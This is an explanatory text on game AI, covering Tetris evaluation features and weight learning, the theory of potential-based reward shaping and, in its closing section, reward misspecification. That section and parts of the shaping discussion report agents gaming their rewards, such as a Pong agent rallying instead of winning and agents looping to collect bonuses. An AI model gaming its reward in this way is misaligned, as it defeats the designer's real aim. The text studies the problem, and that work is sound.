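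Some networks play without search. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained one with 270 million parameters on about 15 billion examples, each giving Stockfish 16's estimate of how good a move was. The network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Its policy is entirely learned, but Stockfish produced the training data by searching with hand-designed pruning rules.

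Chess engines in 2026 still combine learning with human design. Stockfish uses a trained evaluation inside a human-designed search, while Leela uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions. Designers have even started adding chess knowledge to the inputs again. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gives its network inputs showing which pieces attack which others, although a network could in principle work this out from the pieces' squares.

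In games without a large community of engine developers, evaluation is closer to what it was in chess in the 1990s. *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* (2026) compares two ways of setting an evaluation's weights in Dragonchess, a chess variant played on three stacked boards.

The same researchers had earlier taken heuristics from Stockfish and used an evolutionary algorithm to find values for 14 kinds of piece. Their program did better in a tournament than programs using two sets of hand-made weights. The newer program learns 40 weights by TD(λ) self-play, with λ = 0.7, and plays 30% of its training batches against a frozen earlier version of itself. People still chose the 40 features, as Samuel had chosen his 38.

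## Why did a hand-tuned formula beat reinforcement learning at Tetris?

In checkers and Dragonchess, people chose the features and training set the weights. Tetris shows how much can depend on the choice of features. Until 2008, the best published Tetris program used six features and a set of weights that Pierre Dellacherie, by his own account an average player, had found by trial and error. It cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, while RL programs cleared a few thousand at most, mainly because Dellacherie's features described the board better and most of the RL methods tried to predict future scores, which is harder than ranking moves.

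In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the pile leaves no room for the next piece. Researchers usually award one point per line and ignore the falling speed. The program receives the board and the current piece, which has between 9 and 34 possible placements. It simulates each placement, scores the resulting board with a weighted sum of features, and chooses the placement with the highest score. The features, the weights, and the method for finding the weights are separate choices in building such a program.

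### Dellacherie's formula

Working from the program's source code, Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Building Controllers for Tetris*, recovered the formula:

score = −(landing height) + (eroded piece cells) − (row transitions) − (column transitions) − 4 × (holes) − (cumulative wells).

- *Landing height* is the height of the middle of the piece where it comes to rest.
- *Eroded piece cells* is the number of lines the move clears, times the number of the piece's own squares in those lines.
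- *Row transitions* counts the changes between filled and empty along every row. The side walls count as filled.
- *Column transitions* does the same up every column, with the floor counting as filled.
- *Holes* are empty squares with a filled square somewhere above them.
- *Cumulative wells* looks for vertical runs of empty squares with a filled square or a wall on both sides. A run of depth d costs 1 + 2 + … + d, so a well three squares deep costs 6.

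Suppose a square piece arrives on a six-by-six board. The drawing shows the board before the move and after two of the five possible placements, with the new piece marked O.

```
Before      Right       Left
......      ......      ......
......      ......      ......
......      ......      OO....
......      ......      OO....
####..      ....OO      ####..
#####.      #####.      #####.
```

On the right, the piece completes the second row, which disappears along with the lower half of the piece. The piece also buries the empty square in the corner.

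| Feature | Weight | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing height | −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Eroded piece cells | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Row transitions | −1 | 12 | 12 |
| Column transitions | −1 | 8 | 6 |
| Holes | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative wells | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | −25.5 | −22.5 |

The program gives up the line and plays on the left. This choice depends on the weights, since the two placements would tie if the penalty for a hole were 1 instead of 4. The other three placements lose to the left one whatever the size of the weights, as long as the signs are right, because each is worse on at least one feature and better on none. Algorta and Şimşek (2017), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, report that discarding such placements cuts the median number worth considering from 17 to 3. Good features can therefore rule out most placements before anyone chooses exact weights.

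### The scores and how far to trust them

Most of the RL programs used the Bertsekas features: the height of each column, the height difference between each pair of neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. The table gives the main results on boards of roughly standard size. The 2009 scores come from Thiery and Scherrer's *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, and the 2013 score comes from Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer's *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris*.

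| Year | Features | Source of the weights | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Maximum height and holes | RL (value iteration) | About 30 |
| 1996 | Bertsekas | RL (λ-policy iteration) | 3,200 |
| 2001 | Bertsekas | RL (policy gradient) | 6,800 |
| 2003 | Dellacherie | Trial and error by hand | 660,000 |
| 2006 | Bertsekas | Cross-entropy method | 350,000 |
| 2009 | Dellacherie | Cross-entropy method | 17 million |
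| 2009 | Dellacherie plus two | Cross-entropy method | 35 million |
| 2013 | Dellacherie plus three | Classification-based policy iteration | 51 million |

Algorta and Şimşek's table lists the 2006 result under Dellacherie's features, but Thiery and Scherrer, who repeated the experiment, make clear that it used Bertsekas's.

These scores come from games with different rules. Dellacherie's program scored 660,000 in a version close to the original game, where each piece appears inside the board and needs room to move. Most researchers use easier rules, under which the program just chooses a column and an orientation. Under those rules, Thiery and Scherrer measured Dellacherie's program at 5.2 million lines, so its real lead over the 2006 result was about fifteenfold. The average fell to 2.5 million when they removed one row from the board. It fell to 850,000 when they let the program pick a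 move that ended the game even though safer moves were available. Programs that can see the next piece score far higher, and their scores are not comparable with these.

How the game deals its pieces can matter even more. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared choosing each piece independently at random with dealing shuffled sets of all seven, a common rule in commercial versions. On a board 10 squares high, the 2013 method averaged 4,300 lines with independent pieces and about 250,000 with shuffled sets.

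Luck also has a large effect on Tetris scores. They roughly follow a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is about equal to its mean, so the 95% margin of error on an average over N games is about 2/√N of that average. This is 27% for Dellacherie's 660,000, which was averaged over 56 games, and 20% for an average over 100 games. Chance could easily explain a gap of a few per cent between two averages, but not a tenfold gap.

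### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method makes no attempt to predict future scores. It plays whole games with many different sets of weights and concentrates on the ones that do well. In the Tetris experiments it worked like this:

1. Give each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 100.
2. Draw 100 complete sets of weights from these distributions.
3. Play one game with each set.
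4. Keep the ten sets that cleared the most lines.
5. Move each distribution to the mean and variance of those ten sets, then add some noise to the variance.
6. Return to step 2.

For weight j, step 5 is

μ<sub>j</sub> ← (1/10) Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>,  σ<sub>j</sub>² ← (1/10) Σ<sub>i</sub> (w<sub>ij</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>)² + Z,

where i runs over the ten best sets and Z is the noise. If the ten best weights for holes average −13 with a variance of 6, and Z is 4, the next hundred come from a distribution with mean −13 and variance 10.

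The noise was essential. When Thiery and Scherrer ran the method ten times without it on the Bertsekas features, the distributions narrowed too early and final scores were between 100 and 3,000 lines. With the noise term Z fixed at 4, all ten runs reached between 100,000 and 200,000 lines.

Thiery and Scherrer then kept the cross-entropy method and changed the features. With Dellacherie's six features, the program cleared 17 million lines. Adding the number of filled squares above each hole and the number of rows containing a hole raised that to 35 million. Also adding all the Bertsekas features made almost no difference. A related program of theirs won the Tetris event of the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, where board sizes and scoring varied. The second- and third-placed teams had used the same method, so Thiery and Scherrer credited their win to their features.

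CMA-ES is an evolutionary optimiser that resembles cross-entropy but also tracks how the weights vary together. According to Algorta and Şimşek, Amine Boumaza applied it to Tetris in 2009, reached 35 million lines with the extended features, and found weights very close to Dellacherie's, which suggests that the hand-tuned weights were already good.

### Classification-based policy iteration

A value function has to predict how many lines the program will go on to clear from any board. A policy only has to rank the placements of one piece. Doubling every weight would ruin the predictions but leave every move unchanged. Gabillon and colleagues suspected that good Tetris policies were therefore easier to represent than their value functions, and tested an RL method that searches for a policy directly:

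1. Collect a large set of boards, each with a piece to place.
2. On each board, try every placement, then let the current policy make m more moves. Add up the lines cleared and an estimate v of what the final board is worth.
3. Refit v to predict such totals better.
4. Find policy weights whose choices lose as little as possible compared with the best placement on each board.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

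The total for placement a on board s is

Q(s, a) = r<sub>0</sub> + r<sub>1</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub> + v(s<sub>m+1</sub>),

where r<sub>t</sub> is the number of lines cleared at move t. Step 4 looks for the policy π that minimises the average, over all the boards, of

max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − Q(s, π(s)).

The method classifies each board by its best move and counts serious mistakes more heavily than slight ones. If three placements have totals of 5, 4.8 and 1, choosing the second is an error of 0.2 and choosing the third is an error of 4.

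CMA-ES carries out step 4 using totals that the program has already computed, so testing new weights requires no new games. After eight rounds on the full board, the method had simulated 256 million placements, compared with 1.7 billion for cross-entropy. Over 100 training runs, the method averaged 21 million lines and cross-entropy averaged 20 million. The record of 51 million lines came from the best single policy, which Gabillon and colleagues retested over 10,000 games. The best 2009 controller scored 36 million in the same test.

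The record policy used Dellacherie's features, and the boards in step 1 came from games played by the 2009 controller, which had eight features and was itself built on Dellacherie's. That controller kept its pile low, and training improved when the researchers evened out the heights in the sample.

Its weights are also harder to interpret than Dellacherie's. Making a hole usually lowers the score, even though the weight on holes is +2.03. This is because burying an empty square usually adds two column transitions at −6.32 each, and often a new row with a hole at −9.48. Together with the +2.03, these add up to about −20.

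### Features, weights or method?

Gabillon and colleagues also ran three methods with two sets of features on a board 10 squares high. This is the clearest comparison because the rules and the simulator stayed the same.

| Method | Bertsekas features | Dellacherie's features plus three |
|---|---|---|
| λ-policy iteration | 350 | 400 |
| Cross-entropy | 500 | 3,000 |
| Classification-based policy iteration | 500 | 4,300 |

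The better features raised the scores of the two policy-search methods at least sixfold, but did little for the method that relies on a value function. On the full board, switching from λ-policy iteration to cross-entropy while keeping the Bertsekas features raised the score about a hundredfold. Changing to Dellacherie's features then raised it by a further factor of nearly fifty. Replacing Dellacherie's hand-set weights with optimised ones only tripled the score.

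The Tetris results therefore support the claim that, for years, the most important human contribution was the features. They give no reason to think that people set weights better than machines do, and in checkers and chess, learned weights matched or beat hand-tuned ones.

Later work weakened even that advantage. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a neural network on features similar to Bertsekas's. Chen and colleagues list its average as 4,900 lines on the small board, where a weighted sum of the Bertsekas features had reached about 500. A network can apparently combine simple features into something as useful as Dellacherie's. Learning from the raw board was harder. In 2017, Algorta and Şimşek knew of no deep network that played well this way, and the attempts they cite cleared a couple of hundred lines at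 most.

Chen and colleagues returned to the hand-designed features and trained policies on them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. One version averaged 3,829 lines on the small board after 61,440 placements, which took about three minutes. Another, trained on 69 million placements but never on the full board, averaged 32 million lines there. Ordinary RL can now match the 2009 controller, provided it learns a policy directly and someone supplies the features.

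### Tetris with only S and Z pieces

Strong programs play standard Tetris for so long that experiments are slow, so some researchers use only the S and Z pieces, which fit together so badly that games end quickly. A simple hand-coded rule long held the record for this version. It divides the board into five lanes, each two columns wide, and stands every piece upright. S pieces go into the two left lanes and Z pieces into the two right ones. The middle lane is for whichever type came first, and switches to the other once the pile passes a height of 16. Each piece goes into the emptiest lane allowed for its type.

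*High-Dimensional Function Approximation for Knowledge-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues, 2015) measured this rule at 183.6 lines. With the Bertsekas features, cross-entropy averaged 117 lines and CMA-ES 125, while temporal-difference learning was still near zero after a million games. The researchers then replaced the features with *n-tuple networks*, which slide a small window over the board and look up a learned value for each pattern of filled and empty squares. A 3 × 3 window has 512 possible patterns, and the whole network has 36,864 weights. An evolutionary method trained this network to an average of 220 lines. Temporal-difference learning reached 218 with 4 × 4 windows and over four million weights, so its earlier failure was due at least partly to the features.

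Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 write and revise a Tetris controller over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. They did this 60 times, in six groups that received different statements of values, and tested each final program on 100 new games.

| Player | Average lines | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded lane rule | 183.6 | – |
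| Coding agents, range of the six group averages | 180 to 223 | 278.8 |
| n-tuple network, temporal-difference learning | 218 | 294.8 |
| Neural network, temporal-difference learning | 263 | 320 |

Most groups of agents beat the lane rule, but the best trained networks still did better. The agents' programs had only one second of computing time per game, while the published results for the other players don't include a time limit.

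The best agent-written program combined rules with a fitted n-tuple network. It first checked whether the pile could survive the worst possible sequence of pieces for the next few moves, then used the network to rank placements. The worst program used features derived from Dellacherie's and looked two or three moves ahead. Liang and colleagues did not test which of these differences caused the gap.

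## How does reward shaping work, and when does it leave the best policy unchanged?

Tetris gives frequent rewards, since a program that keeps its pile low clears a line about every two and a half pieces. In many other games, the player gets no reward until it reaches a goal. Designers often add rewards for progress in such games, but these can change which policy is best, as with the Pong bonus for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that never changes the best policy, whatever the game.

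### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

Suppose an agent in a corridor can step forward or back and gets a reward only at the far end. Every action earns 0 until it first gets there, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it moves at random, with a wall behind its starting square, it needs an average of 12 steps to reach a goal three squares away and 10,100 to reach one a hundred squares away. If every wrong step sent it back to the start, it would make 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts.

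Even the first success teaches it little. Many RL methods keep a table of *Q-values*, where Q(s, a) estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the standard example, makes this change after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and α a learning rate. If the whole table starts at 0, the first arrival changes only the value of the last step into the goal. The next arrival can change the step before that, so the effect of the reward spreads back by about one square per visit.

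Better exploration only partly solves the problem. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) points out that purely random exploration can take exponentially long, and that even the best general-purpose methods must visit every state at least once in the worst case. Most games have too many states for that. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is could spare the agent most of the search.

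### A corridor with two kinds of bonus

Suppose the goal is three steps away, reaching it earns 1, and γ = 0.9. Without shaping, walking straight there is worth 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step. Walking back and forth forever is worth 0.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step forward and charges nothing for steps back. Walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.52.

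An agent that alternates one step forward with one step back collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26.

The agent now earns more reward by never reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, an agent riding a simulated bicycle similarly learned to ride in circles because it got a bonus for heading towards its goal.

The safe form begins with a score Φ(s) for every state, called the *potential*. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

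F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A potential is an evaluation function like Shannon's, and the agent earns the discounted change in it. In the corridor, an obvious choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal, which gives these extra rewards:

| Move | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 squares away to 2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 | 1.2 |
| From 2 squares away to 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | 1.1 |
| From 1 square away to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
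| Back from 2 squares away to 3 | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 | −0.7 |

Walking straight to the goal is now worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × (1 + 1) = 3.81. Walking back and forth gives rewards that alternate between 1.2 and −0.7, for a total value of (1.2 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.81) = 3.00. Walking straight to the goal is worth 0.81 more, the same gap as without shaping. Shaping has raised the value of both policies by 3, the starting distance.

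### The proof

Take any sequence of states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>T</sub> and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)] + γ[γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)] + γ²[γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) and the second contributes −γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>), so the two cancel. The same happens to every later potential except the last. This is a *telescoping* sum, and it leaves

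Σ<sub>t=0…T−1</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> F(s<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>) = γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>).

If play continues forever, γ<sup>T</sup> shrinks to 0 and so does the first term, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If play ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0, which also makes the first term 0. In both cases only −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) remains, and the agent's actions can't affect the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same.

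*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, derives the result from the Q-values. If Q*(s, a) is the value of an action under perfect play in the original game, its value in the shaped game is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order is unchanged. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, including imperfect ones, so a policy within 0.05 of the best shaped return is also within 0.05 of the best original return.

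Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states that a loop can earn extra reward, but an agent cannot raise its total by looping. The common summary of the theorem, "going round in a loop earns nothing", therefore isn't quite true with discounting. One lap of the corridor's first two squares earns 1.2 − 0.63 = 0.57, and an agent that stands still at the start earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 at every step. The discounted rewards for standing still add up to 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, the same amount that shaping adds to every other policy.

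Without discounting, the loop earns no net shaping reward, for the same reason that a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes this analogy and shows that potential shaping behaves like a gradient in physics.

### In what sense no other bonus is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. For any bonus on transitions that does not have the potential form, some game exists in which the bonus changes the best policy. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless as well, but gives no guidance.)

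Suppose, for simplicity, that rewards are not discounted and an agent can get from A to C either directly or through B. A potential-based bonus adds a total of Φ(C) − Φ(A) on either route, so it doesn't change which route is better. If a bonus does not come from a potential, there must be two routes between the same states with different total bonuses. In a game where the route with the smaller bonus is better by less than that difference, the bonus will make the agent choose the worse route.

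Bonuses that aren't based on a potential can still be harmless in some games. In the corridor, the bonus of 1 per forward step would be harmless if the goal were worth more than about 3.74, because entering the goal would then be better than stepping back to collect another bonus. But a designer has to know the rewards and the layout to work that out, whereas a potential-based bonus is safe without that knowledge.

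Bahrpeyma reviews several methods that use this freedom. Many start from curiosity bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states and can change the best policy. A 2024 method from Forbes and colleagues subtracts each bonus again before the episode ends. Their 2025 method, ADOPS, instead uses the agent's value estimates to correct a bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better than the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. ADOPS is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if training settles on a stable policy, which designers cannot count on in advance.

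Designers often use shaping rewards that aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2022 that applications rarely use unbiased potential-based shaping, and cited OpenAI's Dota 2 agents among the systems with heavily hand-made rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses language models to write the reward functions and states that these rewards can change the best policy. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can still make the agent prefer a different route. A bonus repeated at every step is worse because it accumulates, so it can reward the agent more for staying in the game than for finishing it.

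Any potential that is a function of the state leaves the best policy unchanged, even if it isn't the true potential, and a better one only speeds up learning. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless defends relaxing the guarantee, arguing that designers of large systems seldom know the true potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential with help from a model that interprets images, and relies on the theorem to keep mistakes in the potential from changing the best policy.

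### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners. One receives the extra reward F and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no extra reward but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. The paper shows that if both have the same experiences, they make exactly the same changes to their tables.

On the first step forward in the corridor from three squares away, the shaped learner's error is 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2. The other learner gets no reward, but its starting values are −3 for the current square and −2 for the next, so its error is also 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. Every update matches in this way, so the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses by comparing actions within a state will therefore behave identically for both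 learners. Such rules include picking the highest value and *ε-greedy* choice, which does the same but takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

Wiewiora advised adding the potential to the starting values of a learner that uses a table, and leaving the rewards alone. This is harder with a neural network, where setting the output for one state affects many others, so shaping is still useful there. The exact equivalence no longer holds for such a network, but something similar does for methods like PPO. These train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the return, and judge each action by how much the outcome exceeds the prediction. Shaping helps while the critic is still inaccurate. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that a critic that fully accounts for the potential cancels the shaping, leaving the same prediction errors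 as an unshaped learner with the corresponding critic.

### Where an episode ends

The proof requires the potential at the end of an episode to be 0, which programmers can easily miss. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two ways to finish from a state whose potential is 0. The first finish has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to 0 makes the agent prefer the second again.

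Ng and colleagues dealt with the rewards an agent might receive inside a goal state. Grześ found a problem one step earlier, in the potential that the agent collects on entering that state.

Time limits are harder to handle. Grześ sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in the middle of another episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential when time runs out, reasoning that the game has not really ended. With their limit of 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the term this leaves in the return is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a short limit or γ near 1, the choice could matter much more.

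### Potentials that change, and games with several players

A designer may want to improve the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if each transition uses the potential in force at departure and the one in force at arrival:

F<sub>k</sub>(s, s′) = γΦ<sub>k+1</sub>(s′) − Φ<sub>k</sub>(s).

The sum still telescopes, because the agent loses the same score on leaving a state that it received on entering it. The potentials can come from almost any source. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, for example, use the agent's own current estimate of each state's value.

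Many deep RL learners store transitions and train on them again later, which causes problems if the potential has changed in the meantime. Bahrpeyma warns against keeping the old Φ(s) in a stored transition while updating Φ(s′), because the shaping terms then no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids that error, but each change in the potential then changes the rewards the learner trains on. Wiewiora's equivalence also fails when the potential changes, because no single set of starting values can reproduce a changing potential.

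A potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action can express advice such as "jump here". It also changes how the actions compare, because the shaped Q-values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which subtracts different amounts from different actions. To correct for this, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Wiewiora and colleagues worked out this approach, also in 2003.

With several learning players, the usual target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. If everyone else's policy stays fixed, each player faces an ordinary one-player problem, so the original theorem applies. Grześ reports that Lu and colleagues independently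 proved the same result for players with different private potentials, and also proved the converse.

However, shaping can change which equilibrium the players reach. Grześ discusses a game in which the first player chooses between a safe route, worth 9 to both players, and a risky one. On the risky route, both get 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The outcomes worth 9 and 10 are both equilibria. A potential that favours the safe route keeps both equilibria, but it could easily lead two learners to settle on the outcome worth 9. The rule about endings applies here too, since a large enough potential left on the −10 outcome would make that outcome an equilibrium too.

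### How much faster is learning?

Ng and colleagues reported that shaping substantially reduced learning time in their tests. In one, the agent crossed a grid from corner to corner. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and every step gave a reward of −1. Their potential was the negative of the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. They also tried half that potential, and a harder grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

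A potential Φ(s) equal to the true value of each state under perfect play is close to ideal. Every best action then has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But finding those values requires solving the game first.

Gupta and colleagues studied how much an approximate value function helps a learner. The learner receives an estimate Ṽ(s) of the reward still to come from each state, and the true value is never more than β times the estimate. It caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(s) and scales its exploration bonuses by Ṽ. Once the upper bound on one action's value falls below the value another action can achieve, the learner soon stops trying the first action. It also stops visiting states that can be reached only through that action.

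They proved a bound on the total reward lost while learning. Its leading term grows with the square root of the number of states that remain, not the number in the whole game. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the left, the right half is excluded from the count. In their simulations, the gains were large in this maze and much smaller in a single corridor, which had few wrong turnings to rule out. Estimates with β = 1.2 or 1.5 did about equally well, while very poor ones slowed learning.

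This is good evidence that a designer's rough knowledge can save a lot of exploration. It is weaker evidence for the 1999 formula, because Gupta and colleagues' algorithm uses the estimate as a ceiling and a scale for exploration and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the formula itself with PPO in small grid games from the MiniGrid collection. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has to find the single gap in a line of wall or lava. Touching lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. For comparison, some agents got a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increasing it. The table gives the average success rate over three million training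 steps, with ten runs for each entry.

| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot with lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the gap, although with the larger view the gain over no shaping was barely statistically significant. With a wall and a 7 × 7 view, the unshaped agents already did well, so there was little to gain. The straight-line potential never clearly helped, and with the wall and the small view it made learning significantly slower.

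None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. Moving to a neighbouring square and back takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as going to the goal. The agents nearly always ended up in such loops.

These results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm. The shortest-path potential also requires a full map that the agent never sees, and a designer who has that map could often write down the route instead.

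### Why a safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem compares finished policies by their full returns, but a learner in the middle of training has received only some of the rewards and has poor estimates of the rest. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), so if the learner looks only that far ahead, the potential of s<sub>T</sub> stands in for all later rewards. A chess program uses its score of the board in the same way when it stops searching, and a bad estimate misleads both.

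Reversing the sign of the corridor's potential makes Φ equal to the distance to the goal. The theorem still holds. Going straight to the goal is worth −2.19 and standing still is worth −3.00, so the gap is again 0.81. But the first two steps towards the goal now give rewards of −1.2 and −1.1, while standing still gives only −0.3 a step. Until the agent reaches the goal, the rewards it receives therefore favour standing still. With enough exploration it will eventually learn that going to the goal is better, but if training ends first, it keeps a policy that never reaches the goal.

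Wiewiora's equivalence supports the same warning, because a bad potential has the same effect as bad starting values. If these values are too low, a learner can take exponentially long to find the goal even once. Values that are too high are safer, at least in games without chance, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimated value, so the agent moves on to the others.

Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's initial Q-values don't suit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learner the true state values as its potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0 or 0.01, and its play was steadier at 0.01. When they started at −1 or 1, it had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. At 1, it had to try every action, possibly many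 times, before it could identify the best one. At −1, a poor action could look good because the agent had tried it first.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged, but it raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary step, and can make it consistent with the starting values. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step has a reward of −1. The best setting cancelled this penalty by adding 1 per step, which with γ = 0.99 meant lowering those potentials by 100. Of the settings they tried, the agent solved the task reliably only with this one and with no shift.

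Shifting the potential in this way has a drawback at the end of an episode, where the potential jumps back to 0. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, the best shift made any ending attractive to the agent, including running out of time. In some runs the agent learned very fast, while in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

The lava game shows the same effect with deaths. Its potentials are 0 at an ending and negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava, which ends the episode, earns a positive extra reward. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training, agents with this potential died in 53% of episodes with the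 larger view and 58% with the smaller view, compared with 23% and 19% without shaping.

Other failures are still unexplained. With the wall and the small view, all ten agents without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did, and went round in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward this potential gives for every step spent away from the goal, like the 0.3 for standing still in the corridor. They shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead, but two out of ten new runs still failed.

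## What goes wrong when a designer's reward or rule misses the goal?

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best under the game's original reward. If that reward is a poor measure of what the designer wants, shaping can only help the agent learn the wrong behaviour sooner. Hand-written rules can miss the goal too. If a programmer swaps "up" and "down" in the two-line Pong rule, the paddle moves away from the ball, and anyone who reads the rule can see why. A reward, by contrast, doesn't specify what to do, so the learner looks for whatever behaviour collects the most reward and may find one that the designer never imagined.

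Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent on a reward that a second network had learned from human judgements. The agent learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt recount in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and they call a reward that stands in for the designer's real aim a *proxy*.

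### A bicycle, a footballer and a racing boat

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, starting with just staying upright. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), explains that the agent sensed how the bicycle was leaning and how its handlebars were turning, then chose how hard to turn them and how far to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. After about 500 falls on average, it could balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv saw a great advantage in this approach because the designer needs to know only which situations are good and which are bad, not which action is right.

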